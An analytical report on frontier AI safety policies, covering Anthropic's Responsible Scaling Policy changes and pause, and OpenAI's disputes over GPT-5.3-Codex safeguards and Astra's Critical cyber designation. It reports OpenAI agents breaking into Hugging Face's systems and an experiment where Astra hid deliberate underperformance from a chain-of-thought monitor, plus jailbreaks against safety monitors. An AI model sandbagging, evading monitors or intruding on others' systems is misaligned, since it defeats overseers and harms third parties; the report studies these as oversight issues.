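Anthropic replaced its unconditional commitment to pause with a promise to publish its plans and reasoning. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes these as public goals, "not hard commitments", and says it will grade its own progress. It also says it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal merely because it has failed to reach it.

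Some goals are specific enough for outsiders to judge. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of developing, by January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks of its weapons classifiers. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it ran between April and September. This goal had a deadline and a benchmark that Anthropic did not wholly control, although the company made the comparison itself. Another early goal was only to launch ambitious security research projects, which Anthropic had done by April.

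A Risk Report covers all the models Anthropic has released, and internal models that pose significant additional risks. It must describe the dangers, the evidence about each model, the safeguards, and whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must also state whether Anthropic believes it has crossed a threshold and whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry. Anthropic could therefore continue without the safeguards it recommends to everyone, but it would have to explain the gap publicly.

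The reports also make some revisions easier to follow. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, including the new research and weapons thresholds, so readers can learn that the thresholds have changed without comparing versions of the policy.

### What outside reviewers can add

Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version is significantly redacted. A redaction counts as significant if it removes information readers need to meaningfully judge Anthropic's conclusions. Anthropic decides through its own governance whether each condition is met. As of February 2026, it had concluded that its models did not yet require an outside review, though it was already running pilots.

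When a review is required, the reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on companies like it for income. The reviewer receives a nearly complete report and has about 30 days to comment publicly on the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions. It may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information, but it cannot stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model.

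METR's early reviews had looser terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic did neither, and they did not change their conclusions while it checked the review. However, they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and call their review relatively lightweight. They expected future reviews to have different terms.

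Anthropic has since given METR's staff access similar to an employee's, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), but better access does not necessarily mean that the public learns more. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers go faster. In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The reason for them is plausible, because a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would be useful to anyone trying to do the same, but readers still have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

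They still learn something from that judgement that they would not learn from Anthropic's own report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outside body with access to private data thus publicly questioned how Anthropic applied its own threshold. New York's hiring law did not achieve as much with employers that decided they were exempt.

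Under Version 3.0, Anthropic promised to show complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. Since July 2026, it has had to show the complete version to only 200 employees, while the rest receive one with minimal redactions. The company attributes the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some information. This is reasonable for security, but it means fewer people could notice if a public report left out something important.

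### The threshold and the pause of November 2026

Anthropic also kept changing the research threshold on which its remaining promise to delay depends. Under version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold is reached if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress compared with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI.

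In July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* narrowed the second route. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress, but AI tools kept it steady. Progress would then be twice as fast as without AI, which arguably met the April definition. The July version does not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress is constant or slowing. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. This reason concerns the risk, but the change again removed a way the company could have reached the threshold sooner.

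By the autumn, progress had accelerated. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. A doubling lies well inside that interval, so the estimate alone doesn't show whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought, based on her reading of the report and the policy, that it had.

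On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in a share prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Anthropic had already warned in an earlier version of the prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, so METR's report may not have changed the company's mind. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had published a system card stating, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the prospectus describes where the company's research is heading rather than what a single model can do.

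Version 2.2 required Anthropic to have adequate safeguards before training or deploying a catastrophically dangerous model. Under the newer text, if Anthropic reaches the research threshold, it commits mainly to security research, closer monitoring of its own AI development, and more testing and reporting. It has to delay only if it also has a clear lead or its competitors are demonstrably careful.

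Anthropic still paused the general release of new advanced models in late November and delayed early training of its next model by six weeks, to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. The company planned to use the extra time to move technical staff to safety work and build systems that better protect model weights. Amodei called the delays costly and described the six-week postponement as a proactive step, not a response to a particular safety or security risk.

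The pause is good evidence against the view that Anthropic dropped its promise because it would never stop. It came days after the company's stock market debut, when investors had a strong interest in new products. But Amodei's description fits neither situation in which the policy requires a delay. It fits better with a sentence Anthropic added in April, which says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. That sentence lets Anthropic decide when such a pause begins and ends, and an outsider could not show that the company had broken it.

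## OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex: a dispute over what the framework required

Anthropic's promise to "strongly consider" pausing gives outsiders almost nothing to enforce. OpenAI's safety framework had firmer wording. In February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software, and treated it as having reached a cybersecurity threshold. A table in the framework listed the safeguards for that threshold, and OpenAI did not claim to have all of them in place. OpenAI told critics that the wording was ambiguous and that this model did not need the missing safeguards.

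### The rewrite of April 2025

OpenAI published a "beta" version of its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

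The rewrite dropped the levels "low" and "medium", which OpenAI said had played no operational part in its work, and left two, High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing it. A model is Critical if it creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too. The company had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, so it promised to halt development of any such model until it had. It first applied the Critical level to a later model, Astra.

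OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, a category in which it had rated an earlier model, o1, as medium. To be tracked, a risk now has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The last criterion tends to exclude harm that builds up slowly, such as a loss of public trust. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI will instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of influence operations. It is reasonable to keep the strictest procedure for a short list of dangers, but the framework no longer gives anyone grounds to delay a release because a model is too persuasive.

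A less conspicuous change, the splitting of the old framework's Model Autonomy category, mattered more in 2026. OpenAI kept self-improvement on the tracked list but made long-range autonomy a "research category", an area that the company studies without having set a threshold. Long-range autonomy is a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to complete something like a major cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI's reason was that it did not yet understand the threat well enough. Ten months later, its defence of GPT-5.3-Codex depended on the model not having this capability.

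The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, reviews test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Amendments to the framework follow the same procedure, so the chief executive can approve one without the board's prior approval. Anthropic's board, by contrast, must approve any change to its policy.

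### When a rival has weaker safeguards

The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

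The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards achieve less when attackers can use another company's model. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 percent of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 40 percent. Attackers will go to the rival, so OpenAI could argue that lowering its own figure to 50 percent would add little danger. But other companies with the same clause could reason the same way. Each would remain slightly more careful than the least careful company, which would in effect set the standard for all of them.

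This is close to the escape clause that Karnofsky described, because OpenAI must keep its safeguards in force until it has confirmed what a rival has done. Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, by contrast, doubt about rivals does not favour caution. OpenAI must also announce any adjustment, which is valuable because other companies and governments could then respond.

However, OpenAI can also take rivals into account whenever its Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient. One factor the group weighs is the "baseline risk from other deployments", including the protections other developers use. The framework does not expressly apply the rival clause's conditions to this routine judgement, so a competitor's weak safeguards could influence a decision without any public announcement.

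### Does the framework guarantee anything?

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, take a harsher view of the whole framework. They borrow a method from the study of designed objects for examining what an object makes easy, hard or impossible for its users. A speed bump, for example, discourages fast driving, and a locked gate refuses entry. They sort passages of the framework by whether each one allows, encourages, discourages, requests, demands or refuses an action, separately for OpenAI's leadership, its Safety Advisory Group and its board committee.

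They conclude that the framework requests evaluations of a few risks but requires none, encourages the release of models with medium capabilities, and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones. They also find that OpenAI prioritizes evaluating risks in only three of the 24 categories in a catalogue of AI risks.

The finding about the chief executive is well supported. OpenAI states that its leadership can reject the advisory group's recommendations or decide without the group, and the board intervenes only if it chooses to. But the other findings depend on questionable classifications. Coggins and colleagues say the framework "encourages" the release of medium models because OpenAI deleted the word "medium" from it, but the deletion at most allows their release. The count of 24 categories includes environmental harm and the devaluation of human effort, which few would expect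 a policy on mass-casualty risks to cover. The paper also doesn't report whether a second person independently sorted the same passages and got the same results.

The paper's larger problem is how it treats obligations. The framework states that High systems "must have" sufficient safeguards before deployment, and its main table has a column of items that begin with "Require", but the paper's tables do not classify those items. The paper rules out demands partly because the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but one could say the same of a contract. By that reasoning, a much stricter voluntary policy would get the same result, so the method measures the lack of an enforcer more than the policy's wording.

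A framework can gain or lose an enforcer while its wording stays the same. Coggins and colleagues published their paper in September 2025, the same month California's governor signed Senate Bill 53, which allowed the state to fine large developers from January 2026 for not following their own frameworks. Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically study how OpenAI's framework interacts with regulation. The dispute that soon followed was about one of the "Require" lines they had left unclassified.

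### How OpenAI came to treat the model as High

A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of valuable software flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (5 February 2026) describes three tests for this.

| Test | What the model had to do | Result |
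|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | Solve professional-level hacking puzzles | About the same as the previous Codex model |
| CVE-Bench | Find and exploit real flaws in web applications | 90 percent, up from 87 |
| Cyber Range | Carry out complete attacks on a simulated network | 12 of 15 scenarios, up from 8 |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's marks on all three tests. The company considers this necessary but not sufficient for High, because the simulated networks lacked the active defences a real target might have. Irregular, an outside testing firm, also tried the model on a set of realistic multi-stage scenarios, and the model solved none of them. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out, so it treated the model as High, a precautionary activation like Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.

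To prevent misuse by customers, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, ran automated monitors over conversations, tracked suspicious accounts, and required heavy users of risky functions to verify their identity. Outside testers spent 1,375 hours trying to defeat one of the monitors and found six jailbreaks that worked on every example they were given. The UK AI Security Institute developed another after about ten hours. OpenAI decided that the six should not block the launch, partly because it could still detect and ban people who used them. It was up to the company to judge whether that "sufficiently" minimised the risk.

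Misalignment is a separate danger, in which the model itself acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex for five months, but only after the fact. It concedes that such monitoring cannot prevent harm well enough to be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". In a safeguards report, the company argues that its protections are sufficient.

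In a note in the same part of the system card, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous. The framework could be read as requiring these safeguards for any internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI said it had intended to require them only when the model also had long-range autonomy.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required and had thereby broken California law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied, because the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in indirect tests and the company's internal experts agreed. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous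 to him.

### The two readings, line by line

The disagreement comes down to a few passages in the framework.

| Passage | What it states | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, risk column | "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model able to bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine its handling of all other risks | OpenAI's |
| Cybersecurity, safeguards column | "Require" High-standard safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" | The critics' |
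| Entry for long-range autonomy | Require a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category | Unclear |
| Appendix on misaligned models | Lack of autonomy is one of five claims that can show the safeguards are sufficient | The critics' |

OpenAI's reading fits the table's purpose. The risk column describes outsiders launching more attacks and a model escaping the company's controls. Safeguards against misalignment address the second danger, which the table mentions only in combination with long-range autonomy. One could argue that they are unnecessary for a model without that autonomy. The heading of the safeguards column also uses the word "guidelines", which is weaker than "requirements".

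But the line that imposes the requirement doesn't mention autonomy. It applies only to large-scale internal deployment, and the line above it applies only to external deployment. Whoever wrote the column knew how to limit a requirement and did not limit this one to autonomous models. Rules also often apply more widely than the danger behind them. A speed limit outside a school is there to protect children, but drivers must obey it even when no children are in sight. A simple rule is easier to follow and check than one that depends on the danger being present.

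The entry for long-range autonomy is harder to interpret. Read literally, it requires a misalignment report for any High model, including one that is High only in biology. OpenAI had been treating models as High in biology since July 2025, so this reading would impose a much wider duty than the cybersecurity table does. But the entry appears under the heading "potential response", and a neighbouring entry refers to a "discovered" capability, so OpenAI could plausibly say that the entry applies only once a model turns out to have long-range autonomy.

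The appendix is the best evidence against OpenAI. It lists ways to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm, including showing that the model cannot act autonomously. If a lack of autonomy removed the requirement altogether, there would be little reason to list it as a way to meet the requirement. The more natural interpretation is that OpenAI owed a safeguards case for GPT-5.3-Codex and could have based it on the model's limited autonomy.

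Overall, the text supports the critics. OpenAI's reading may well be what the drafters intended, but it requires moving a condition from the column about risks to the column about safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, also finds the wording unambiguous. That is true of the requirement itself, but slightly too strong for the document as a whole because of the entry on long-range autonomy.

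OpenAI could instead have argued that all the safeguards were voluntary, because the framework's duties apply to systems that "reach" High and it had not found that GPT-5.3-Codex did. Unlike Anthropic's 2025 policy, the framework has no explicit rule that a company must treat a model as having crossed the threshold when in doubt. But OpenAI had announced that it was "activating the associated safeguards", which a reader would naturally take to mean all of them.

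### Autonomy without a test

Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, the company still had to know whether the model had long-range autonomy. In the system card, OpenAI admits it had no robust tests or thresholds for this and relied on indirect tests such as Terminal-Bench, which measures work at a computer's command line. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3 percent on version 2.0 of that test and its predecessor scored 64 percent. OpenAI did not state what score would have indicated long-range autonomy.

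The other evidence is mixed. The definition requires a model to be able to carry out a severe attack without human direction, including deceiving people where necessary. The failure on Irregular's scenarios suggests that GPT-5.3-Codex fell short. However, a US government testing centre found it still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI itself wrote that the model's performance on the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". An informed person could reasonably think the model lacked the capability, but OpenAI had not ruled it out.

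OpenAI had treated this kind of doubt about cybersecurity as a reason to apply safeguards, but for autonomy it treated the lack of a positive finding as a reason not to apply them. In the hypothetical test of 20 tasks, the same two rules led to opposite decisions for scores from 6 to 14. OpenAI did not explain why it used the stricter rule for cybersecurity and the more lenient one for autonomy in the same document and for the same model.

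A practical explanation is that OpenAI had safeguards against misuse ready, after what it called a months-long effort, but was still building those against misalignment. A company in that position has a strong interest in concluding that a model lacks the capability that would make the unfinished safeguards compulsory. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, as saying that the old policy created enormous pressure "to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. The pressure does not prove that OpenAI did either, but it is a good reason to have someone outside the company decide whether a model has the capability.

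OpenAI diluted its framework by reinterpreting it, whatever the drafters intended, because its reading required less of the company than the text did. It published that reading with the launch, when it already knew which safeguards it lacked. But it disclosed the issue in its own system card, and outsiders might not have noticed otherwise. The episode would look better if OpenAI had amended the text first. The amendment procedure is not onerous, and publishing a revised framework a month before the launch would have given critics time to object.

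### What California's law adds

Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify material changes to it. It also forbids misleading statements about compliance. Since the law took effect in January 2026, a developer that fails to follow its framework could be breaking the law as well as damaging its reputation.

The legislature decided which harms a framework must address, and according to Nolan these are incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, so a plan based only on that definition could miss disasters that the law covers. But the law lets the company choose the capability threshold, the tests and the safeguards. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, says the legal minimum is for a company to adopt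 a plan of its choice, be honest about it, and change it as needed. OpenAI could therefore have deleted the line about misalignment before the launch, explained why, and faced no allegation of breaking it.

Only the state, through its Attorney General, can impose the penalties. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, gives the maximum as $1 million per violation and compares it with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation at the time. That is like fining someone with $730,000 one dollar. Several violations could bring the total into the millions, but Mowshowitz says he would not delay the release by even a day to avoid a fine that size. The safeguards can be expensive by comparison. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI said stronger security for evaluating and training models had required "substantial engineering work". The law's main effect may be on reputation, because the public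 can understand "OpenAI broke the law" more easily than an argument about a table.

There has been little visible enforcement. In February, the Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same misalignment safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). The incident makes the danger those safeguards address much less hypothetical, but it involved later models, so it doesn't establish what GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

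The July incident fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules of California's Senate Bill 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and the public learned of it because OpenAI revealed it. A coalition of 15 states has demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The demand puts political pressure on OpenAI but is not a penalty under the California law.

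Other jurisdictions have mostly followed the same model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires companies to publish frameworks and follow them, and the European Union's Code of Practice places similar obligations on its signatories. Gallagher objects that all three let developers decide what a framework contains and do the checking themselves. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 differs by requiring audits. An independent auditor could have helped in the OpenAI dispute, because the framework contained a specific line and the auditor could have decided before the launch whether it applied. But an audit achieves less if the company can decide that it is exempt, as New York City's hiring law shows.

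### Whether liability leads companies to promise less

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. If OpenAI had never written the line about misalignment, the Midas Project would have had no breach to allege, even though the model and its danger would have been the same. Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI did break the law, but he complains that the law punishes it for making good commitments and for admitting that it had not met them. A rival with a vaguer framework or a less candid system card would have faced less legal risk.

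The clearest evidence that companies respond in this way comes from Anthropic. Shortly before the California law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the compliance document as much thinner, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic's more detailed promises therefore stayed in a voluntary document. Gallagher advocates stricter rules, and lawyers may have drafted only what the statute required, though liability would be expected to have that effect.

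OpenAI published its own separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026. The more important question is whether the specific requirements are in the document that a state can enforce. Having two documents does not prove that a company is avoiding liability, since a statute may require information that a technical policy doesn't need.

Liability cannot explain all of the weakened promises, because companies already had enough other motives to weaken them. Google deleted its commitment not to develop AI for weapons, and OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, months before California passed its law. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause from a voluntary policy.

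Liability does not necessarily make texts vaguer. OpenAI responded to the dispute by promising to state the autonomy condition more explicitly in future versions of the framework. That would make the framework clearer and might satisfy critics who ask only for precise wording. But it would also make the framework less demanding, because it would confirm that a model with High cyber capability needs the misalignment safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy.

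One remedy is for the law to set minimum contents for a framework, so that a company cannot reduce its exposure by leaving out the difficult parts. According to Gallagher, the policy writer Dean Ball considers the lack of such detail in the California law a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to define the best standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators should not write the standards but denies that companies must therefore write them. In American accounting, a specialist nonprofit body writes the standards under the oversight of a federal regulator, so a company does not write the rules for its own audit. Frontier AI has no such body. If it did, OpenAI could have asked that body in January 2026 what the line about misalignment meant, and would have had to accept the answer.

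## OpenAI's Astra: the first model at the Critical level

In August 2026, six months after releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's framework, which prescribes stopping work in response. OpenAI had never had to apply this part of the framework before, and it released Astra four weeks later.

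### A halt with a condition

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to create working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems", with suitable tools but without human help. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers do not know about, and a hardened system is one with strong defences. The second is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal. OpenAI was concerned that one person with such a model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems.

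If a model reaches this level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". The framework's appendix describes safeguards for High models only, and in April 2025 OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Kasirzadeh had criticised Anthropic's first policy for leaving its highest levels undefined. OpenAI also left the safeguards for its highest level undefined, but it at least required development to halt until they were specified.

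The condition for ending the halt is fairly easy to meet. OpenAI had to stop development only until it had specified a standard for safeguards, which a company can do in an afternoon, while building the safeguards may take months. But a Critical model also needs adequate safeguards during development, so OpenAI could then continue only with those in place.

### From 6 August to 3 September

OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on the evening of 6 August and published it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements and began monitoring all agentic use of the model. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*,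 2026).

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed further pauses. The company had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI also told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

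The Critical designation came on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and the release began two days later.

| Date | What OpenAI did | What the framework asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements | Extra safeguards if OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical |
| 18 August | Continued some Astra training and testing under the new controls | The same |
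| 28 August | Restarted its largest training run | The same |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical | A halt, unless OpenAI has specified a Critical standard |
| 3 September | Began the release, with advanced cyber functions restricted | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk |

The last column follows the wording literally and treats Astra as Critical only from the day OpenAI said so, which is open to dispute.

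### Whether OpenAI had to stop everything

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the framework as a commitment to pause development once a model reaches the threshold. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. Whether it should have done so depends on when Astra reached Critical and when OpenAI specified the standard.

The framework requires a halt when a model has the capability, and it has no rule that doubt counts as a finding. OpenAI could therefore argue that no halt was due before 1 September. But a company could then delay the halt by delaying the finding, while the model was just as dangerous. OpenAI also seems to have taken the doubt seriously, since it tightened its controls within a day.

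If doubt was enough to require a halt, OpenAI should have stopped on 7 August unless it already had a standard. It listed some controls that day, including isolated test environments and encryption of the model's weights, so it could argue that it specified the standard and ended the halt at once. But on 18 August it wrote that it had defined its stronger requirements over several weeks and had only started to implement them. It first published an account of what a Critical model needs on 1 September, four days after restarting its largest run.

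That run was for future versions of Astra, and the framework does not make clear whether "further development" includes a model's successors. It also does not require OpenAI to publish or date the standard, or to have an outsider approve it. OpenAI may have complied throughout, but it has not published enough for anyone else to confirm this.

OpenAI departed more clearly from its stated expectation that it would update the framework before any model reached Critical. Although an expectation is weaker than a promise, the update would have given outsiders a standard to examine before OpenAI had a model to measure against it.

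### The standard and its author

OpenAI wrote the Critical standard itself, while it already had the model. *Path to Astra* sets two aims for the safeguards. They must robustly prevent attackers from using Astra for the kinds of attack in the Critical definition. They must also quickly detect and contain unauthorised harmful actions by the model, as a second defence behind a "very high standard for alignment". OpenAI gave no figure for "robustly", "quickly" or "very high".

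Some of the requirements announced on 18 August are more exact. A single breach must not be enough to give a model unauthorised access to the internet. The monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If it reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An auditor with access could check whether OpenAI follows these rules. But the rules are in a blog post, so OpenAI can change them without amending the framework.

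OpenAI offers a less restricted version of Astra, called Daybreak Blue, to vetted users who defend computer systems. The company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Daybreak Blue completed 92 percent of a set of tasks that involved writing demonstration exploits, while the ordinary version completed 2.4 percent. The restriction on cyber functions therefore made a large difference, at least for requests like those in the test.

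The evidence on monitoring is less reassuring. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting, and Astra can control that text better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one experiment, researchers told each model to do badly on a test and hide it. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's attempts but fewer than 11 percent of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably if Astra attempted it.

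This matters for the threshold as well as the safeguards, because a company that cannot detect deliberate underperformance may also underestimate what a model can do. However, OpenAI had instructed Astra to deceive, and in a simulated attack, a monitor that also saw the model's actions caught every case. In the company's other tests, Astra respected security restrictions more often than Sol did.

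A numerical standard set in advance would have made such results easier to judge. If OpenAI had written in 2025 that monitors must catch 95 percent of hidden underperformance in tests, Astra would have failed, and OpenAI would have had to improve the monitors, withhold the model or publicly lower the figure. The actual standard had no figure, so OpenAI could report that Astra was harder to monitor and still find its safeguards sufficient. OpenAI's leadership made that decision on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group.

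### How strong the evidence for Critical was

OpenAI seems to have applied the capability threshold strictly. Its experts asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, without giving it ideas or directing its research. The model produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted its attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It succeeded against the operating system within 12 hours.

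These are serious results, but the definition calls for "many" hardened systems and flaws "of all severity levels". The outside testing firm Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A company that wanted to avoid the designation could have cited these findings to argue that the evidence was incomplete.

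In February, OpenAI had taken the opposite approach with GPT-5.3-Codex. It decided that some safeguards were unnecessary because it had not found that the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI may have been stricter with Astra because of what it learned in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. But the designation was also less burdensome by September, because OpenAI had already strengthened the safeguards and was ready to release the model.

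The system card gives no pass mark for Critical in cybersecurity, so OpenAI must have relied on judgement. For biology, it set preliminary marks on four tests, and Astra missed them all. In one test, a model had to rank variants of a gene-therapy virus by how efficiently they package DNA. The mark was a correlation of 0.6 between predicted and real results, and Astra scored 0.528. OpenAI admits that setting such marks is difficult. It consulted 14 outside experts for the three newest tests, which is a small version of the surveys Campos and colleagues proposed.

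Other outsiders tested particular parts of the safeguards. Four private firms searched for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute had limited time, could not finish testing the model as an agent, and made no claim about whether Astra would evade a monitor. The nonprofit SecureBio tested biological capabilities and safeguards. These tests gave OpenAI more credible evidence than it could have produced alone, but none of the testers wrote the Critical standard or could stop the release.

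### What slowed OpenAI down

The July attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra, and the Critical finding came within weeks of each other. It is therefore easy to credit the threshold with measures that OpenAI took because of the attack. OpenAI's announcements make it possible to tell which event prompted many of the measures.

| Measure | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Stopping models in research systems from running code or using tools with internet access | July incident |
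| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | July incident |
| Monitoring training and tests with tools for all models at least as capable as Sol | Not tied to the Critical level |
| Holding back the largest training run | Both |
| Pausing Astra work that fell short of the new requirements | Critical finding |
| Monitoring every other use of tools by Astra | Critical finding |
| Restricting access to Astra's advanced cyber functions | Critical finding |

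OpenAI's statements about the cause are not entirely consistent. On 18 August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. Yet *Path to Astra* describes the two-week pause as a response to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI did not give the dates of the pause, but if it began in July, much of it was over before the company had doubts about Astra. In the first week of August, an OpenAI employee told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported.

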